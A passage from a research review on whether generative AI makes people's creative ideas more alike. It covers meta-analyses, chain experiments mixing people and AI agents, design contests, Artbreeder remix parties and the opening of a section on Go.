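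In the two AI conditions, non-native English speakers could use their own language with the AI, which then translated their answers. The 84 people who did so produced the most varied metaphors (0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers), but they had chosen to use their own language, so they may have differed from the others in further ways. Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors in the role of each participant. Every resulting pool was less varied than every human pool, including the one from people with AI ideas.

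### Results across many studies

Two teams have combined such experiments in meta-analyses. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Ideas from AI alone were about as creative as people's (−0.05 standard deviations). People working with AI did better than people without it by 0.27 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.53).

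The effect varied widely around that average. Laypeople gained 0.65 standard deviations, while academic and business participants gained nothing measurable. Help from AI had a large effect on product ideas (0.74) and almost none on creative writing (0.05). Studies with GPT-3.5 found larger gains (0.59) than studies with GPT-4 (0.09), although GPT-4 did better when working alone. Six of the 21 results came from Lee and Chung's tasks, all of which used GPT-3.5, so this comparison doesn't show that GPT-3.5 helps people more.

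Holzner and colleagues found that ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse among people who used AI. This estimate comes from only six results in four studies, with 1,017 participants. One of the four appears to compare people's stories with stories by 60 language models, rather than testing whether AI help makes people's own stories more alike. Without the most extreme result, the drop is 0.66.

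de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, had more to work with and found a smaller effect. They combined 61 results from 19 studies, and their conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) puts the increase in similarity at 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random piece of work made with AI would be more typical of its group than a random unaided piece about 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. With Holzner and colleagues' 0.86, it would be 73 per cent. The estimate from 19 studies deserves more weight, though neither average can predict what happens in a particular task.

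De Rooij and Biskjaer found that the effect was stronger in idea-generation tasks that restrict what a sensible answer can be about than in open tests of divergent thinking. Inventing a toy from a brick and a fan is one such restricted task. A tight brief may lead many people to give the AI the same request and receive the same answer, because it leaves them less choice of direction.

### After the tool is gone

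In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested with 61 students whether people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using ChatGPT. Students used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, then were tested without it on the seventh day and again about a month later. Their creative performance fell back once they no longer had ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike.

This result is surprising because, in the laboratory work on human examples, the arbitrary word endings in invented names faded within minutes. But those participants read a few names once, while the students had five days of practice. The students could have learned how ChatGPT structures an answer or which kinds of idea it tends to produce. Either would shift people's own average, a change that the simple averaging model leaves out.

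Sixty-one people is a small sample for measuring similarity, because a few similar answers can considerably change the group's overall similarity. It is also unclear how much of the lasting resemblance is in the ideas and how much is in the writing. De Rooij and Biskjaer's analyses likewise suggest that homogenization may continue after people stop working with AI, but few studies have followed people for long.

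There is better evidence that people keep using an AI's wording, at least briefly. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people chat briefly with a chatbot. Participants began to use the chatbot's words, and still did so after an unrelated task and when they had to choose between words. Writing with AI can also shift opinions. *Technohybridism* cites an experiment in which people wrote with a model set to favour one side of a debate and afterwards reported attitudes closer to that side.

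### Whether AI examples pull harder than human ones

These experiments mostly compared people who saw AI examples with people who saw no examples, so they don't show that an AI example influences people more than a human example does.

| Study | What the AI supplied | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Story openings from GPT-4 | Nothing |
| *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* | Free use of GPT-3.5 | Nothing, or a web search |
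| Anderson, Shah and Kreminski | Free use of ChatGPT | A creativity tool without AI |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | Pictures from Midjourney V4 | Nothing, or Google Images |
| *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* | Ideas on request | Nothing |
| Dong and Yakura | Metaphors or explanations from GPT-4o | Nothing |

The web search and Google Images come closest to human examples, since people had made most of what participants would have found at the time. Fixation was nearly as strong with Google Images as with Midjourney. However, the fixation score counts features of the example avatar that everyone saw, so it doesn't measure how strongly either set of pictures attracted people.

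None of these studies matched AI and human examples for quality. Raters in several experiments preferred AI ideas, and people have more reason to follow a good idea. In Sio and colleagues' meta-analysis of design studies, people who copied more closely also tended to produce better solutions. AI text is also often longer and more polished, and people are probably more willing to use a suggestion they asked for than one they were given. Any of these differences could make AI examples look more influential than human ones, even if their source had no effect.

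Even if AI and human examples influence each person equally, AI examples could also narrow the pool of ideas more if they are more alike. In the averaging and copying models, suppose that every person sees one example and that the weight on it is 0.25, as in the story experiment. Suppose also that unaided ideas have a variance of 1 and that the AI's ideas have the same average. The third row uses data from Terwiesch and colleagues, in which GPT-4's product ideas had about three-quarters of the variance of the students' ideas.

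| What each person sees | Variance if people average | Variance if people copy or ignore |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A different human idea | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| A different AI idea | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| The same AI idea as everyone else | 0.56 | 0.75 |

If people average, comparing the last group with the first gives a loss of 0.44, but different human examples would have caused 0.37 of that. If people either copy the example or ignore it, different human examples don't reduce variety, and the whole loss of 0.25 comes from giving everyone the same idea. This loss grows with the weight. At a weight of 0.9, which may be nearer to the toy experiment, one shared idea would leave a variance of only 0.10.

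Shared human examples can also narrow a pool of ideas, as happened when the students searched for umbrella uses and found the same list. To test whether AI examples in themselves influence people more than human ones, an experimenter would have to show some people AI ideas and others human ideas of equal length and rated quality, without revealing the source. Within each group, some people would see the same idea and others different ones. None of the studies in the table did this.

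## Experiments in which AI ideas enter a chain

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared AI examples with human ones. Each participant read six uses for an object before writing a new one, and the researchers varied how many of the six came from ChatGPT. They matched the AI and human ideas for length but not for quality. Each answer became an example for later participants, so the researchers could also see whether the influence built up.

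### Six examples, some of them from ChatGPT

The 844 volunteers came from 48 countries and wrote 3,414 ideas. About three-quarters of the volunteers came through a newsletter for creative professionals or a Reddit forum that shares interesting websites. Volunteers earned no money, but the researchers told them how creative they were compared with other people and with AI. Each volunteer could write ideas for up to five objects (a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle), with a different condition for each object.

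In the control condition, all six examples came from people. In the low-exposure conditions, two came from ChatGPT, and in the high-exposure conditions, more did. At both levels, the researchers labelled the AI ideas in one condition and left them unlabelled in another. They used ChatGPT-3.5, the free version at the time, and had it write thousands of ideas in advance without showing it anybody else's. Its ideas averaged 25 words at first. When the researchers asked for about five words, the average fell to 4.4, close to the 4.6 for people's ideas.

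The first volunteer in each chain saw human examples from an earlier study, and new answers gradually replaced those examples. The researchers planned 175 chains of 20 answers, with separate chains for each condition.

The experiment was meant to imitate passive exposure, but the volunteers had to rank all six examples by creativity, and afterwards they learned how well their ranking agreed with a scoring model's. Someone who scrolls past an AI-written suggestion doesn't evaluate it this way, so the experiment may overstate the influence of such suggestions. The volunteers ranked human examples too, so the ranking alone can't explain a difference between conditions.

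Ideas in the all-human chains became more alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated the median cosine distance, multiplied by 100, between answers at the same position in parallel chains, such as all the fourth answers about a tyre. This distance fell by 0.39 points with each position (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.73), or about 7 points over a whole chain. High exposure raised the trend by 0.53 points per position without labels and 0.57 with them, turning the fall into a slight rise. Low exposure did not reliably change the trend.

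The ideas in each high-exposure condition were also more varied overall. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the diversity of random samples of 50 ideas using Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither condition tends to score higher and 1 when one always does. Delta was 0.26 without labels and 0.31 with them, so a high-exposure sample was more varied than an all-human sample roughly 63 to 66 per cent of the time. With two AI ideas among the six, delta was 0.11 without labels, and they detected no gain with labels.

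Average creativity scores from OCSAI, the automated scorer, were nearly the same in all five conditions, and they did not change differently along the chains. People who saw more AI ideas therefore wrote more varied ideas but not more original ones.

The evidence for a gain in diversity is strong enough to warrant an explanation, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals for the two changes in trend begin at 0.06 and 0.10, barely above zero. The samples of 50 ideas were drawn repeatedly from the same pool of about 137 per object and condition, so the very small p-values for the overall difference make the evidence look stronger than it is.

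Ashkinaze and colleagues explain the result as a partial reset. Volunteers who see only each other's ideas converge, and ideas from outside the chain interrupt that convergence. Random noise can help groups in a similar way. Youngblood and colleagues describe a game where each player had to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had. Centrally placed bots that made a few random choices helped people get out of dead ends, but noisier bots and bots at the edges did not.

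However, the trend is in the distance between parallel chains, whose members never saw answers from other chains. That distance fell, so the chains must have drifted towards the same ideas rather than each settling on its own theme. The theory of iterated learning predicts this when people share habits of thought. The AI ideas may therefore have helped mainly by replacing examples that reflected those habits.

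### Labels and difficult objects

Overall, diversity rose by about the same amount whether or not labels showed volunteers which ideas came from ChatGPT. This fits explanations in which an example influences people through its content, such as anchoring and memory, better than those that depend on people wanting a human author's approval. But the experiment's introduction told every volunteer that some ideas would come from AI, so those who saw no labels could still guess which ones. This may have made the two versions more alike.

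The results were less simple when Ashkinaze and colleagues looked at who borrowed from the AI. Before starting, the volunteers estimated what percentage of other people they were more creative than. The researchers then measured how similar each person's answer was to the closest AI example that person had seen. This similarity tends to rise with the number of AI examples, because more examples give more chances of a close match, so the useful comparison is between labelled and unlabelled versions.

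Among people who rated their own creativity low, labels weakened the effect of seeing more AI ideas. The increase from low to high exposure was 7.8 points smaller with labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. Labels made no detectable difference among people who rated themselves highly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that confident people judge an idea on its merits and pay less attention to its source. Both results are model predictions for people in the bottom and top tenth of self-rated creativity, and the first is only modestly significant (p = .03).

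When the AI ideas were labelled, volunteers also seemed to borrow more for harder objects, meaning those for which the control condition's ideas were least original. With high exposure, the rank correlation between difficulty and borrowing was 0.8 with labels and 0.3 without. But there were only five objects, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.8, positive or negative, about 13 per cent of the time. It is plausible that people turn to a known AI source when they are stuck, but this result is weak evidence for it.

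Other experiments have had mixed results. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite one by Angel Hwang and Andrea Stevenson Won, in which people brainstormed with a partner that gave pre-programmed replies. Those who learned that the partner was a chatbot had more creative ideas. Hwang and Won attributed this to the novelty of the situation, which has presumably worn off. People also sometimes think less of poems and pictures when they believe a machine made them, which would make them borrow less. Since some people trust AI ideas more and others less, a small average effect could result from large effects in opposite directions.

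### Networks of storytellers

In the tyre experiment, ChatGPT supplied ideas but did not read other people's. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), AI agents joined a network and, like its other members, read stories, chose one and rewrote it.

Shiiku and colleagues compared a network of people, a network of GPT-4o agents and a mixed one. Each network was a grid of five rows and five columns. In each of 25 rounds, the participant at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and added details and ideas to it. Each person took part only once. Every network began with the same story, in which John can't find his door key and then hears his cat playing with it inside the house. The researchers did not tell participants that some stories might come from AI. A separate group of 100 people later rated the stories'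 creativity from 1 to 5.

| Network | Average creativity | Change in creativity, first to last round | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| AI only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.88 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.86 |

The AI-only network produced the most creative stories and, at first, the most varied. Its diversity then fell by 0.034, while the mixed network's rose by 0.098 and ended highest. People stayed close to the original story, and the words "John", "cat" and "keys" lasted to the end only in the human-only network. The AI agents soon dropped these words and moved towards space and dreams, using words such as "celestial" and "danced". In the mixed network, people's stories fell between these two styles.

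The diversity measure, TF-IDF, counts the words that stories share and gives more weight to rare ones, so two versions of the same plot score as different if they use different words.

Shiiku and colleagues also ran only one network per condition. They report 879 people and 996 calls to GPT-4o, which is enough for three networks of 625 stories (25 positions over 25 rounds), one for each condition. In the music market run by Salganik and colleagues, eight worlds that started alike ended up with different hits. With one network each, nobody can tell how much of the difference between people, AI agents and mixtures is due to chance in what a few participants wrote early on. The totals also imply that the mixed network had 254 people and 371 AI contributions, about 59 per cent AI, although Shiiku and colleagues describe it as an equal mixture.

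The latest version, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), is much larger, with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. The AI-only networks again lost diversity over time. Mixed networks had the highest diversity throughout and high creativity, whereas the mixed network in the first study had the lowest average rating. People in mixed networks wrote more varied stories than people who saw only human stories. Combining different models, such as GPT and Claude, in one network brought part of the benefit. A conference abstract on the same project, *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, adds that people in mixed networks became more creative and that AI agents stayed more varied when they interacted with people.

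### Searching for a hidden word

Stories have no correct version, so a study of stories can't show whether more variety helps a group reach a goal. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite". After each guess, players saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word, calculated from embeddings. The hidden word itself scored about 202. Each player had ten guesses, and the next player saw the best guess so far as a hint. Each game had ten rounds, and each condition had 200 games.

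In some games, a different person played each of the ten rounds. In others, one person played every round, or Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In mixed games, people and Gemini each played about half the rounds, in random order, and the people did not know that a hint might come from AI.

Mixed groups scored highest, averaging 88 for the best guess in each round, compared with 65 for AI-only groups. They improved fastest early on. AI-only groups stopped improving after about five rounds. Human groups improved sharply around rounds seven and eight and had caught up with the mixed groups by the end, so the main benefit of mixing humans and AI was speed.

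A language model sorted the rounds by strategy and classed 99 per cent of AI-only rounds as staying close to the hint, whether the hint was good or bad. People searched further away when the hint had a low score and closer when it had a high one. Distinct words made up 37 per cent of guesses in AI-only games, compared with 58 per cent in mixed games and 86 per cent for people playing alone. When a person took over, their guesses could move the group out of an unproductive area, and Gemini then did better than it did alone.

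People in mixed games scored about as well as people in human groups, though they used more distinct words. Most of the gain therefore came from the AI playing better.

Li and colleagues then tried to get the AI-only groups to search more widely. Passing on all earlier guesses instead of only the best one did not help, nor did giving the models advice or changing the temperature. Alternating Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the average score to 73, closing about a third of the gap between Gemini alone and the groups that mixed AI with people. A second model therefore provides some of the benefit of adding a person, at least in a game with one-word answers.

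### One person in an AI writing chain

People might add more variety at some points in a chain than at others. Li and colleagues tested this with story writing in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026). Each story went through six steps. One contributor planned it and the next wrote it. Then, in each of two rounds, one contributor reviewed it and another revised it. GPT-4 Turbo took the steps that people didn't. Each story responded to one of four short writing prompts, and 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7.

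Stories from all-AI chains had higher average ratings than stories from all-human chains (5.10 versus 4.35) but were much more alike. The average embedding distance between stories on the same prompt was 0.19 for AI and 0.53 for people. For example, two separate AI chains produced stories about a researcher who treated a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter, and only the researcher's background differed. Stories from human chains also became more alike as contributors built on one another's work, with the distance falling by 0.11 between the first draft and the second revision.

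In the mixed chains, people took one role and AI took the rest. Reviewing and revising each occur twice in a chain, so the chains where people took either of those roles had two people. The table shows the results for the final stories.

| Human role | People per chain | Diversity of final stories | Change in diversity after the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Writing | 1 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
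| Reviewing | 2 | 0.21 | Small rise, as in all-AI chains |
| Revising | 2 | 0.40 | +0.23 |

People added the most variety when they planned or revised. A plan decides what happens in the story, and the AI writer and revisers largely kept to it. When people wrote the first draft, their stories were about as varied as those that came from human plans, but AI revisers then removed more of this variety. Human reviewers added almost none because the AI revisers rarely used their comments, though chains with human reviewers had the highest average creativity, at 5.33.

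Human revisers worked last, so no later step could smooth their changes away. Their stories had the lowest average rating of the four roles (4.54), though the differences in creativity between roles were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues recommend having the person plan the story, which kept ratings near those of all-AI chains. Having people revise produced slightly more diverse stories, but it used twice as many people.

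Even with the best placement, the stories were much less varied than those in all-human chains. The experiment also showed how hard it has become to keep AI out of a human control group. Li and colleagues removed 40 of the 467 stories, either because the contributor had admitted using AI, had apparently imported text, or had submitted a suspiciously similar story about a dragon, or because the story built on such work.

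### A strategy that almost nobody found alone

AI kept contributing until the end of these experiments. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people keep an AI's discovery after the AI is gone.

Their 1,155 participants moved through small networks of positions joined by links. Each link added or subtracted points, and players had ten moves to collect as many as possible. They could see only the links leading out of their current position. Players who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points. Those who accepted three early losses of 50 points each could reach links worth 400 points each and earn up to 2,650 in total.

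The experiment compared fifteen populations made up only of people with fifteen in which three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The machines were small neural networks that had learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks. Four generations of eight people followed. Each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying the same networks alone. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Later they had to solve new networks, so they needed to learn the general rule, not just a route.

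In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that lineage. In all fifteen populations that began with machines, people learned it in the next generation. It survived in all four later generations in nine of them and died out in the other six. Between 30 and 50 per cent of people in each generation described it in their own words.

People in populations that began with machines outscored the others, but their lead shrank from about 405 points in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the fourth. The strategy still lasted much better than the norms that researchers planted in the dark-room experiments, where estimates drifted back towards what people saw for themselves. This is probably because players could see who scored best, and 87 per cent of them chose to learn from that person or machine. In simulations, Brinkmann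 and colleagues found that a machine's discovery lasts when people seldom find it themselves, can easily learn it and can see that it works better. It disappeared when scores were unreliable or the strategy was hard to pass on.

Open-ended ideas, such as new uses for a tyre, rarely come with such a score, so this experiment is more relevant to techniques and methods than to stories or product names. Machines can also pass on mistakes. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned from human judgements with a slight bias (53 per cent one way) and exaggerated it to 65 per cent. People who then interacted with the network moved from 50 to 61 per cent. An equivalent chain of people did not exaggerate the bias.

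### Why AI added variety in some studies and removed it in others

The experiments agree that people add variety to groups of AI models. They disagree on whether AI adds variety to groups of people.

| Study | Mixed groups compared with people only | Mixed groups compared with AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, uses for objects | More varied with high exposure | Not tested |
| Shiiku and colleagues, stories | More varied | More varied by the end |
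| Li and colleagues, word search | Fewer distinct words | More distinct words |
| Li and colleagues, writing roles | Less varied | More varied, except when people only reviewed |

The one-off experiments also found a loss of diversity. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers given ideas from GPT-4 produced stories that were more alike than those of writers who saw no examples. The control group in the tyre experiment, however, saw six human examples. Human examples also make people's ideas more alike, so it is easier for a group shown AI examples to match that control group's diversity.

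The averaging model makes this concrete. Suppose that people's own ideas have a variance of 1 and the weight on examples is w. A share p of the examples are fresh AI ideas with variance v and the same average as people's ideas, and the rest come from the previous person. The long-run variance is then

((1 − w)² + w²pv) / (1 − w²(1 − p))

The table uses w = 0.5 and, as in the previous section, v = 0.75 for fresh AI ideas.

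| What people see | Long-run variance |
|---|---|
| No examples | 1.00 |
| Human ideas from their own chain | 0.33 |
| One-third fresh AI ideas | 0.38 |
| Two-thirds fresh AI ideas | 0.41 |
| Two-thirds one repeated AI idea | 0.27 |

In this model, a chain with two-thirds fresh AI ideas produces more variety than an all-human chain (0.41 against 0.33) but much less than working alone (1.00), so whether AI appears to increase or reduce diversity depends on the comparison. Fresh AI ideas increase variety in the model whenever they are more varied than the ideas the chain would otherwise pass on. Ashkinaze and colleagues had no group without examples, so their result does not show that AI makes people's ideas more varied than they would have been with no influence.

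Whether the AI ideas are fresh or repeated also matters, as the last row shows. Ashkinaze and colleagues drew on a large stock of ideas that ChatGPT had written without seeing the chain, so the AI examples a volunteer saw did not depend on what earlier volunteers had written. The uses task is also the one in which Terwiesch and colleagues found the smallest gap in variety between people and AI. By contrast, the people who invented toys from a brick and a fan all gave ChatGPT the same problem and often got similar ideas.

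*Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, a 2026 extension of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, supports this explanation. It used ten AI personas to generate 300 different story plots, and the stories people wrote from them stayed about as varied as stories written without AI. The averaging model would still predict some loss of variety here, while the copying model, in which people mostly take over one idea whole, would predict little or none.

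Some of the disagreement between studies also comes from how they measure similarity and variety. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared answers of a few words, which leave little room for a shared AI style. In the one-off writing experiments, people could keep the AI's sentences, so the similarity scores reflect wording as well as ideas. Shiiku and colleagues used word counts, which treat rewording as variety and so probably favour agents that change the vocabulary. In the word search, a falling number of distinct words is partly a sign of success, because players close to the target have fewer sensible guesses left.

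Another explanation, from Ashkinaze and colleagues, is that working with an AI system narrows the range of people's ideas, while only seeing its ideas widens it. This may be true, since people who ask for an idea can submit it almost unchanged. But the one-off studies also differ from theirs in the comparison group, the task and the supply of ideas, and nobody has varied only how people encounter the AI's ideas.

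### Why models kept the input in some studies and dropped it in others

Youngblood and colleagues write that people preserve what they receive while models discard it. That fits the stories about John and his key, but in the writing chains AI contributors mostly kept the story. According to a language model that coded the changes, 44 per cent of the AI contributors' changes were paraphrases and another 10 per cent added detail, while people more often dropped or transformed elements. In the word search, too, Gemini almost never left the neighbourhood of the hint.

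The instructions explain part of this. Shiiku and colleagues asked for creative elaboration with new details and ideas, and GPT-4o provided it. Revisers in the writing chains had to improve a story in response to a review. In the word search, moving far from the hint risked a lower score.

The starting text also affects how much a chain drifts. In an all-AI writing chain, the draft that a model revises is already the kind of story the model would write, so the story doesn't drift. The story of John and his cat came from outside, and over many rounds the agents replaced it with themes that GPT-4o readily produces. Iterated learning predicts both results, because chains move towards the learners' prior and stay there once they reach it. This prediction also fits the writing chains that began with a human draft, where AI revisers made the stories more alike.

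The gap widens with the number of steps. If a model keeps 90 per cent of a story's elements in each rewrite, 81 per cent remain after the two revisions in the writing chains, but only 7 per cent after 25 rounds. A model that makes small changes at each step can therefore seem to preserve its input in a short chain but not in a long one.

This does not explain why people kept John for 25 rounds but dropped so much in the writing chains. John's story is short and complete and ends with a joke, so it gives people more reason to embellish it than to fix it. The human writers in the other study worked from long drafts and a list of weaknesses. They also began with a loose prompt, so their stories differed from the start, while everyone in the grid inherited the same plot. That is probably why people's stories looked less varied than AI's in the grid and much more varied in the writing chains.

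## Evidence from contests, platforms and published work

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose which examples each person saw, and few participants had much to gain from a good idea. People who enter cash contests, play Go professionally or publish books have more at stake. But they also choose what to look at, and several things change at once, so when their ideas grow more alike, the cause is harder to identify. They may be imitating what they have seen, but the same software may also have written the work, different people may now be writing, or fashions may have changed.

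### Contests where entrants see each other's work

Companies often ask the public for ideas or designs and pay for the best ones. In a blind contest, entrants can't see each other's work. In an open contest, everyone can see the entries so far, so the contest resembles a chain whose members compete.

For *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments*, Wooten and Ulrich (2015) ran eight graphic design contests, some blind and some open, on commercial websites to compare the two formats. They received 665 entries from 224 designers within a week. Target consumers gave 11,380 quality ratings, and students sorted the entries into groups of similar designs.

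When designers could see other entries, their designs were more alike early in the contest. Seeing good work also helped designers who entered only once. The quality of their entries rose with that of the best earlier entry if they could see it, and fell if they couldn't. Among those who entered several times, designers whose earlier entries were better improved more in blind contests, where other entries were hidden. Quality also varied more in blind contests, which suits a company that needs only one winner.

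Open contests attracted more entries because more people joined, not because each person entered more often. The extra entries help the company, but a slightly smaller spread in quality can cancel the benefit. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 60 entries in a blind contest lies, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If an open contest draws 80 entries but their spread is a tenth smaller, the best lies only about 2.2 of those standard deviations above that contest's mean. The open contest would need better average entries to make up the difference.

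Visibility can also change who enters. A designer who likes to adapt existing work may prefer an open contest, and one who fears theft may avoid it, so some of the similarity among entries could come from who joined. Ratings can also make entries more similar when a company scores them during the contest, because everyone learns the same client's taste even if nobody sees a rival's design.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which open contests produce higher average quality but substantially less originality than blind ones. It cites four works to support this trade-off. The newest is a 2026 working paper on visual design by Wu, Aridor and Timoshenko. The other three support it less directly because they address slightly different questions.

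In *Improving Online Idea Generation Platforms and Customizing the Task Structure*, Luo and Toubia (2015) studied websites where consumers suggest ideas without competing in a contest. Across more than 6,000 participants, other people's ideas helped those who knew little about the subject more than those who knew a lot. Luo and Toubia advise against showing such ideas to knowledgeable people straight away. In *Seeker Exemplars and Quantitative Ideation Outcomes in Crowdsourcing Contests*, Koh and Cheung (2022) ran a contest where the sponsor, not rival entrants, supplied the examples. Entrants can take a sponsor's examples as a hint about what the sponsor wants, so following them is partly good strategy. Koh and Cheung measured how many ideas people considered, shortlisted and selected, and found that examples close to the problem had different effects from unrelated ones.

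### Too many rival ideas

In experiments published in 2021, Hofstetter, Dahl, Aryobsei and Herrmann varied how many rival ideas people saw. They first ran six contests for companies on Atizo, a European ideas website, on subjects such as new kinds of pillow. Each entrant saw either two or ten earlier ideas. The 540 entrants submitted 850 ideas, and the most original ideas won 50 Swiss francs each. The best ideas from entrants who saw ten earlier ideas averaged 2.38 for originality on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.63 for those who saw two. The best ideas from the ten-idea group also scored slightly lower for usefulness, though that difference was only marginally significant.

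In three further experiments, nearly 2,400 online workers competed for a bonus by naming unusual uses for a brick. Within each experiment, the researchers told everyone that the same number of entries already existed, so that a longer list did not imply a smaller chance of winning. The table shows how raters scored each person's best idea for innovativeness. The first row uses a seven-point scale and the others a five-point scale, so only figures within a row are comparable.

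| Task and instructions | Ideas shown | Few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company contests | 2 or 10 | 3.53 | 3.38 |
| Brick, ideas presented as rivals' entries | 5 or 50 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Brick, ideas presented as examples | 5 or 50 | 3.06 | 3.10 |
| Brick, rivals' entries, told that the ban on copying limits them | 5 or 50 | 2.76 | 2.51 |
| Brick, rivals' entries, told not to copy but to express ideas freely | 5 or 50 | 2.68 | 2.79 |
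| Brick, rivals' entries | 3 or 100 | 3.63 | 3.42 |

Long lists harmed people only when they saw the ideas as competition and felt limited by them. When the researchers presented 50 ideas just as examples, people's best ideas were no worse, and they had more ideas and more original ones, so reading time can't explain the harm. Hofstetter and colleagues think a long list of rival ideas makes people feel they can't express their own, even when plenty of uses remain. People who said they knew the subject well did worse after only ten ideas, while less expert people were less affected until the list grew longer.

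In the experiment that compared rivals' entries with examples, 34 of the 1,794 submitted uses were identical to one on the list, nearly all from people who had seen 50 ideas. Copying can't explain why the quality of people's best ideas fell only in the contest, because people copied about equally often whether the ideas came from rivals or were just examples. Discouragement is a separate way for examples to reduce originality, and it can do so without making people's ideas resemble the examples.

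The researchers also built an ideas website and ran three contests on it, each lasting three days, with 828 participants. Some people could browse the full list of entries, which grew to several hundred. Others saw only four random entries, and others saw entries grouped by similarity. On a seven-point scale, the best ideas averaged 4.36 with the full list, 4.49 with four entries and 4.62 with groups. These gains are small, but the change to the website is simple.

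The main experiments show the harm of seeing many ideas instead of a few. None had a group that saw no ideas, so they don't show the harm of opening a blind contest. Hofstetter and colleagues also scored each person's best idea, not how similar different people's ideas were. Wooten and Ulrich's contests are the better evidence on similarity, although there were only eight.

In their review of mixed groups of people and AI, Youngblood and colleagues describe a caption-writing contest between people working alone and people with help from a language model. Those with help produced more captions with less effort and felt less ownership of them, but the funniest captions came mostly from people working alone. The entrants with help used the AI themselves, so the contest can't show what happens to someone who only reads AI captions.

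### Remixed pictures on Artbreeder

Artbreeder is a website where people make pictures with AI image generators, usually by combining existing pictures and adding a text prompt. Since April 2024 it has held daily "remix parties". The site posts a starting picture, and users can remix any picture in the party. They are told to keep some aspect of the original and take it in a new direction. The site records which pictures went into each new one, so every party is a branching chain that begins with the starting picture.

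Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, collected 130,882 pictures from 368 parties over 13 months. (Youngblood and colleagues refer to these as 130,882 lineages in their review, but the figure counts pictures.) Youngblood, Nusz and Simon turned each picture into an embedding and trained a statistical model on half of the parties to estimate how probable any picture was. Pictures from the other half counted as novel if the model gave them a low probability. They measured a picture's complexity by the number of regions a program divided it into.

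Youngblood, Nusz and Simon report that the pictures became simpler, less novel and more alike over time, and moved towards common themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. But the measured drift is very small. The table shows how many standard deviations each property of a new picture changes by when the factor on the left rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

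| Factor | Novelty | Complexity | Distance from parent pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the parent pictures | +0.457 | +0.052 | +0.261 |
| Number of parent pictures | −0.130 | No clear effect | +0.192 |
| Distance between the parents | +0.030 | No clear effect | +0.347 |
| Novelty of the text prompt | +0.253 | +0.042 | −0.024 |
| Time of entry in the party | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Steps from the seed | No clear effect | +0.009 | −0.038 |

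Later pictures were slightly less novel and slightly simpler. But pictures more steps from the seed were no less novel and were marginally more complex, contrary to the paper's summary. They differed less from their parents, so people seem to have made smaller changes further along the chain. These figures leave out drift the parents had already undergone, so the total drift may be larger.

None of the measures compares pictures across branches. The evidence that branches moved towards the same themes comes from the researchers' inspection of the pictures and their embeddings. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is far less precise than the size of the collection suggests.

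The figures for parents fit the averaging model better. A picture inherited a little under half of its parents' unusualness. If this continued at every step, only about 2 per cent of a seed's unusualness would remain after five remixes. Combining more parents made the result less novel, as expected if blending cancels out peculiarities. Parents that differed more from each other gave a slightly more novel result. An unusual prompt also helped, which suggests that pictures stayed unusual largely because users added fresh material.

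Users also chose which pictures to build on. A picture one standard deviation more novel than average received about 4 per cent more likes but about 1 per cent fewer remixes. A picture that was more complex by the same amount received about 7 per cent fewer remixes. People may admire an intricate picture but find a plain one easier to work with. The model explains only 9 per cent of the variation in how often people remixed a picture, so the preference holds on average but does little to predict how often any one picture is remixed.

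Several things other than imitation could produce the drift. The image generators learned from particular collections of pictures and produce some themes more easily than others. The party instructions require people to keep part of the original. Users may choose steampunk because they know it earns likes. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon raise these possibilities and point out that their data can't separate them. There is also no human-only party for comparison, because every picture came from an AI generator. Artbreeder therefore provides evidence of how a community of AI users behaves, but little evidence about passive exposure.

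### Go after AlphaGo

Professional games of Go, an East Asian board game, offer a cleaner test of influence because players may study with an AI program at home but must find their own moves in a tournament. The record of these games also goes back about four centuries.

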